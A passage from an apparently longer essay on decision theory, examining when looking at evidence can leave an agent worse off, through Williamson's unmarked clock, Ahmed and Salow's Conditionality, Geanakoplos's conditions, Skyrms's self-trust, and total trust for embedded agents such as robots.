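In *Don't look now*, Ahmed and Salow (2017) show that the theorem can fail for the reader of Williamson's unmarked clock. Their clock has 60 positions, but a clock with twelve gives the same probabilities. Before looking, the reader thinks the hand is equally likely to be at an odd or an even number. If the hand is at 3 when she looks, she conditionalizes on its being at 2, 3 or 4. Two of these are even, so she becomes 2/3 confident that the number is even. If it is at 4, she becomes 2/3 confident that the number is odd. Wherever the hand is, she ends up favouring the wrong answer.

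Now suppose someone offers her two tickets at 60 cents each. One pays a dollar if the number is odd, and the other pays a dollar if it is even. Before looking, she values each ticket at 50 cents and buys neither. After looking, she values the losing ticket at 67 cents and the winning ticket at 33 cents, so she buys the losing one. She loses 60 cents every time, and she can work this out before she looks.

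She can't correct the mistake by reasoning that the "even" ticket loses whenever her evidence is $E_3$, because she would have to know that her evidence is $E_3$, and the externalist denies that she does. The proof fails here because she learns $E_3$ only when the hand is at 3, which has probability 1/12, while $E_3$ is true with probability 3/12.

An internalist will object that people can always tell what their evidence is. Ahmed and Salow don't try to settle this, but argue that the advice to look before deciding isn't the platitude it seems to be if it depends on such a disputed claim.

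Ahmed and Salow also argue that the reader can act on beliefs she is unable to identify. They use the ancient story of Chrysippus's dog, which comes to three paths, smells no prey on two of them, and runs down the third. The dog acts rationally on its belief that the prey took the third path, without knowing that it has this belief.

A more serious objection is that someone who glimpses a clock will be most confident of the middle position. If she gives it 80% and each neighbour 10%, she will buy the winning ticket. Ahmed and Salow answer that she still faces a sure loss, at a suitable price, whenever she gives each neighbour more than 25%. For example, with 40% in the middle and 30% on each side, she would buy the losing ticket at 55 cents.

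They add that such a spread is plausible for someone who, when forced to guess the hand's position, is right a third of the time and never off by more than one. But if her beliefs follow her guesses, she will profit. When she guesses 3, she assigns a probability of one third to each of 2, 3 and 4 and buys the "even" ticket, and the hand is at 2 or 4 two thirds of the time. The table compares readers who can buy tickets at 60 cents and who, when they misidentify their evidence, are off by one position, equally often in either direction.

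| What the reader does after looking | How often her ticket wins | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Always conditionalizes on her true evidence | Never | Loses 60 cents |
| Identifies her evidence 80% of the time and conditionalizes on what she takes it to be | 20% | Loses 40 cents |
| Identifies it a third of the time and conditionalizes on what she takes it to be | 67% | Gains 6.7 cents |
| Identifies it 80% of the time and uses Gallow's rule | 80% | Gains 20 cents |

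The sure loss, where anyone who bets against the reader always wins, therefore requires her beliefs to track the hand perfectly. For an agent that makes mistakes, looking is harmful when its confidence doesn't match its actual error rates.

### Making an action depend on the facts

Ahmed and Salow propose replacing Good's advice, without concluding that externalism is false. Under their principle, Conditionality, an agent should make its action depend on the answer to a question whenever it can do so freely. For instance, someone betting on a coin could program a computer to choose heads or tails according to whether it rains. Two of the four possible programs ignore the rain and always bet heads or always bet tails. Since the bettor can pick either of these, the best program can't be worse than the best simple bet.

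The same reasoning favours choosing a policy in advance. It holds even if the agent never learns the answer, and even if the agent doesn't maximise expected value, as long as its preferences form a consistent ranking. Looking is worthwhile when it makes the agent's action depend on the facts in a good way, but the clock-reader's purchases depend on the position of the hand in exactly the wrong way.

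### Overlapping evidence that does no harm

Looking at evidence can be harmless even when the evidence doesn't form a partition. *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus* (Geanakoplos 2021, first circulated in 1989) identifies three conditions under which looking is harmless. Let $E(w)$ be the set of worlds that the agent considers possible in world $w$.

1. The agent never rules out the true world, so $w$ is in $E(w)$.
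2. If the agent knows something, it knows that it knows it. Formally, if $w'$ is in $E(w)$, then $E(w')$ is contained in $E(w)$.
3. The sets are nested, meaning that any two of them either have no world in common or one contains the other.

If an agent that conditionalizes meets all three conditions, its information never makes it worse off on average than coarser information that forms a partition, or no information at all. If any condition fails, there is some decision in which the extra information leaves it worse off on average. The clock-reader violates the last two conditions. When the hand is at 3, she considers 4 possible and rules out 5. If the hand were at 4, she would consider 5 possible.

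One of Geanakoplos's harmless cases is a scientist who would notice gamma rays if the ozone layer were decaying but wouldn't notice their absence. She is certain when the layer is decaying and undecided when it isn't, so her evidence overlaps but is nested. Suppose decay has a probability of 1/2, and acting gains 1 if the layer is decaying and loses 2 if it isn't. Without information, she should do nothing. With it, she acts only when the layer is decaying and gains 0.5 on average.

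Das argues that externalists can't rely on nested evidence, because an agent may have several senses that fail independently. In his example, a person about to enter a room is 99% confident that a wall is red and, independently, 99% confident that it is sandalwood. If the wall is red, she will learn that by looking. If it is white, a red light will make it look red, and she will learn nothing about the colour. Smell works the same way for the wood, with perfume causing the error.

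She can then accept a gamble that pays \$100 if the wall is both red and sandalwood, and loses \$5,000 otherwise. Before entering, she expects to lose \$1.49 on the gamble, so she would decline. But if exactly one sense deceives her, the other raises her confidence to 99% and she accepts. Looking first costs her 99 cents on average.

Embedded agents usually have several sensors, but that alone doesn't make the example a worry for them, because it requires the person to respond differently to a red wall and to a white wall that looks red. A robot whose camera sent the same signal in both cases would respond the same way to both. If it conditioned on the signals, it would learn nothing from them and decline the gamble.

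Geanakoplos's first condition also excludes misreading. A robot that conditionalizes on "hot" when its register holds "cold" has ruled out the true world, so his theorem doesn't guarantee that reading the register is safe.

### Updates that fall short of certainty

Jeffrey's rule doesn't make the agent certain of a result, so Good's proof doesn't directly apply. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the theorem to such updates. In Skyrms's summary, the agent treats the probabilities it might end up with as the possible results of the experiment. It must also trust them, in the sense that for every possible set of final probabilities $p$,

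$$P_{\text{old}}(A \mid P_{\text{new}} = p) = p(A).$$

This is the self-trust condition again, now applied to all the agent's later probabilities together. The possible final probabilities form a partition, and in each cell the agent's new beliefs are its old ones conditional on that cell, so Good's proof still applies. Skyrms shows that the proof needs nothing else from Jeffrey's rule. The result holds even if the agent changes its mind only by thinking.

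The condition implies that present belief equals expected future belief, but it is stronger. The clock-reader expects her probability for "even" to be 1/3 half the time and 2/3 half the time, which averages to her present 1/2. She meets the weaker requirement but still loses every bet. She violates the stronger condition because the number is certain to be odd whenever she ends up 2/3 confident that it is even.

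Huttegger's *Learning experiences and the value of knowledge* (2014) shows, in the other direction, that a condition of this kind must hold if an agent with finitely many possibilities can't foresee that learning will lead it to harmful decisions. *Superconditioning* (2024) shows that a general form of the condition holds exactly when conditionalization in some model could have produced the change in belief. An agent that satisfies this general form therefore resembles the roommate whose evidence is hidden.

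### Trusting a later self that is unsure of itself

An embedded agent may also misjudge its own beliefs, and no such agent can satisfy Skyrms's condition. Given that its later probabilities are $p$, the agent is now certain that they are $p$, while $p$ itself leaves this in doubt. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, ask instead when an agent would let its later self make any decision on its behalf. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition called total trust. For every quantity $X$, such as the payoff of a bet, and every threshold $t$,

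$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[X \mid \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[X] \geq t\big] \geq t.$$

In words, if the agent learned that its later self would value a bet at $t$ or more, it would now value the bet at $t$ or more. The clock-reader violates this because she values the "even" ticket at 67 cents exactly when it is worthless.

Suppose an agent assigns 50% probability to each of two possibilities, $a$ and $b$. If $a$ is true, its later self will be 90% confident of $a$. If $b$ is true, its later self will be 80% confident of $b$. Either way the later self will be closer to the truth, so the agent should let it decide. Yet the agent's expected later probability of $a$ is 55%. Safe learning therefore doesn't require the agent's expected future belief to match its current one, and the clock example showed that a match doesn't guarantee safety.

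A bookmaker could still take 5 cents from this agent by trading a ticket at whatever price the agent later thinks fair, as in the earlier scheme. Dorst and colleagues prove that total trust rules out a sure loss when the terms of each bet are fixed in advance. They are inclined to doubt that losses on bets with variable terms show irrationality.

### What the agent can check about itself

An agent with a finite model of its sensors can check any of these conditions within the model before making an observation. Checking whether they hold in the world is harder because no number of successful trials can prove that a fallible agent will never rule out the truth, although a single misreading shows that it sometimes does.

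Total trust and Skyrms's condition concern averages, so trials can provide evidence about them. An engineer could send the robot known signals and record how often claims are true when the robot gives them a probability of about 70%. For the robot that gave fire a probability of 69.2% when 60.6% was correct, the engineer would need about 130 such cases for the difference to reach twice the standard error.

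Total trust is the more practical target, because it tolerates some errors and the agent can limit its tests to the decisions it expects to face. Dorst and colleagues similarly distinguish trusting a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather from trusting her about everything. But each test result is another input, which the agent may also misread or misremember. Past averages are also poor evidence about faults that occur only in new conditions, such as the heat of a fire.

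### Decide first, or change the update

An agent that expects to use information badly, and can't change how it will respond, should make its decision before looking. This follows from comparing the expected results of looking and not looking, which is also how Good defended looking. If an externalist like Zendejas Medina is right that a rational agent conditionalizes on whatever it learns, the clock-reader can avoid buying the losing ticket only by refusing to look or by committing herself beforehand.

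She should refuse to look only for certain decisions. Suppose a 60-cent ticket pays a dollar if the hand is between 1 and 6. Without looking, she wouldn't buy it. If she looks and conditionalizes on her true evidence, she buys it exactly when it wins, and gains 20 cents on average. The same glance costs her 60 cents when the bet is on odd and even numbers.

The alternative is to change the update, and the best reason to do so comes from Conditionality. A designer who can choose the agent's responses in advance can always choose to ignore the input, so the best set of responses does at least as well on average as not looking. Gallow's rule achieves this for the clock. The reader's planned updates form a partition even though her evidence doesn't, so Good's proof applies to the updates.

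Gallow's rule also prevents self-deception with the three cups. Refusing information doesn't prevent it, because the woman who wants to believe she is popular doesn't want to refuse the information.

Changing the update works only if the assumed error rates are right. If the clock-reader uses Gallow's rule for 80% accuracy but identifies the position only half the time, she pays 60 cents for bets she wins only half the time, and loses an average of 10 cents per bet. A designer who has measured the error rates should therefore change the update. If nobody knows them well enough, the agent may do better to decide first.
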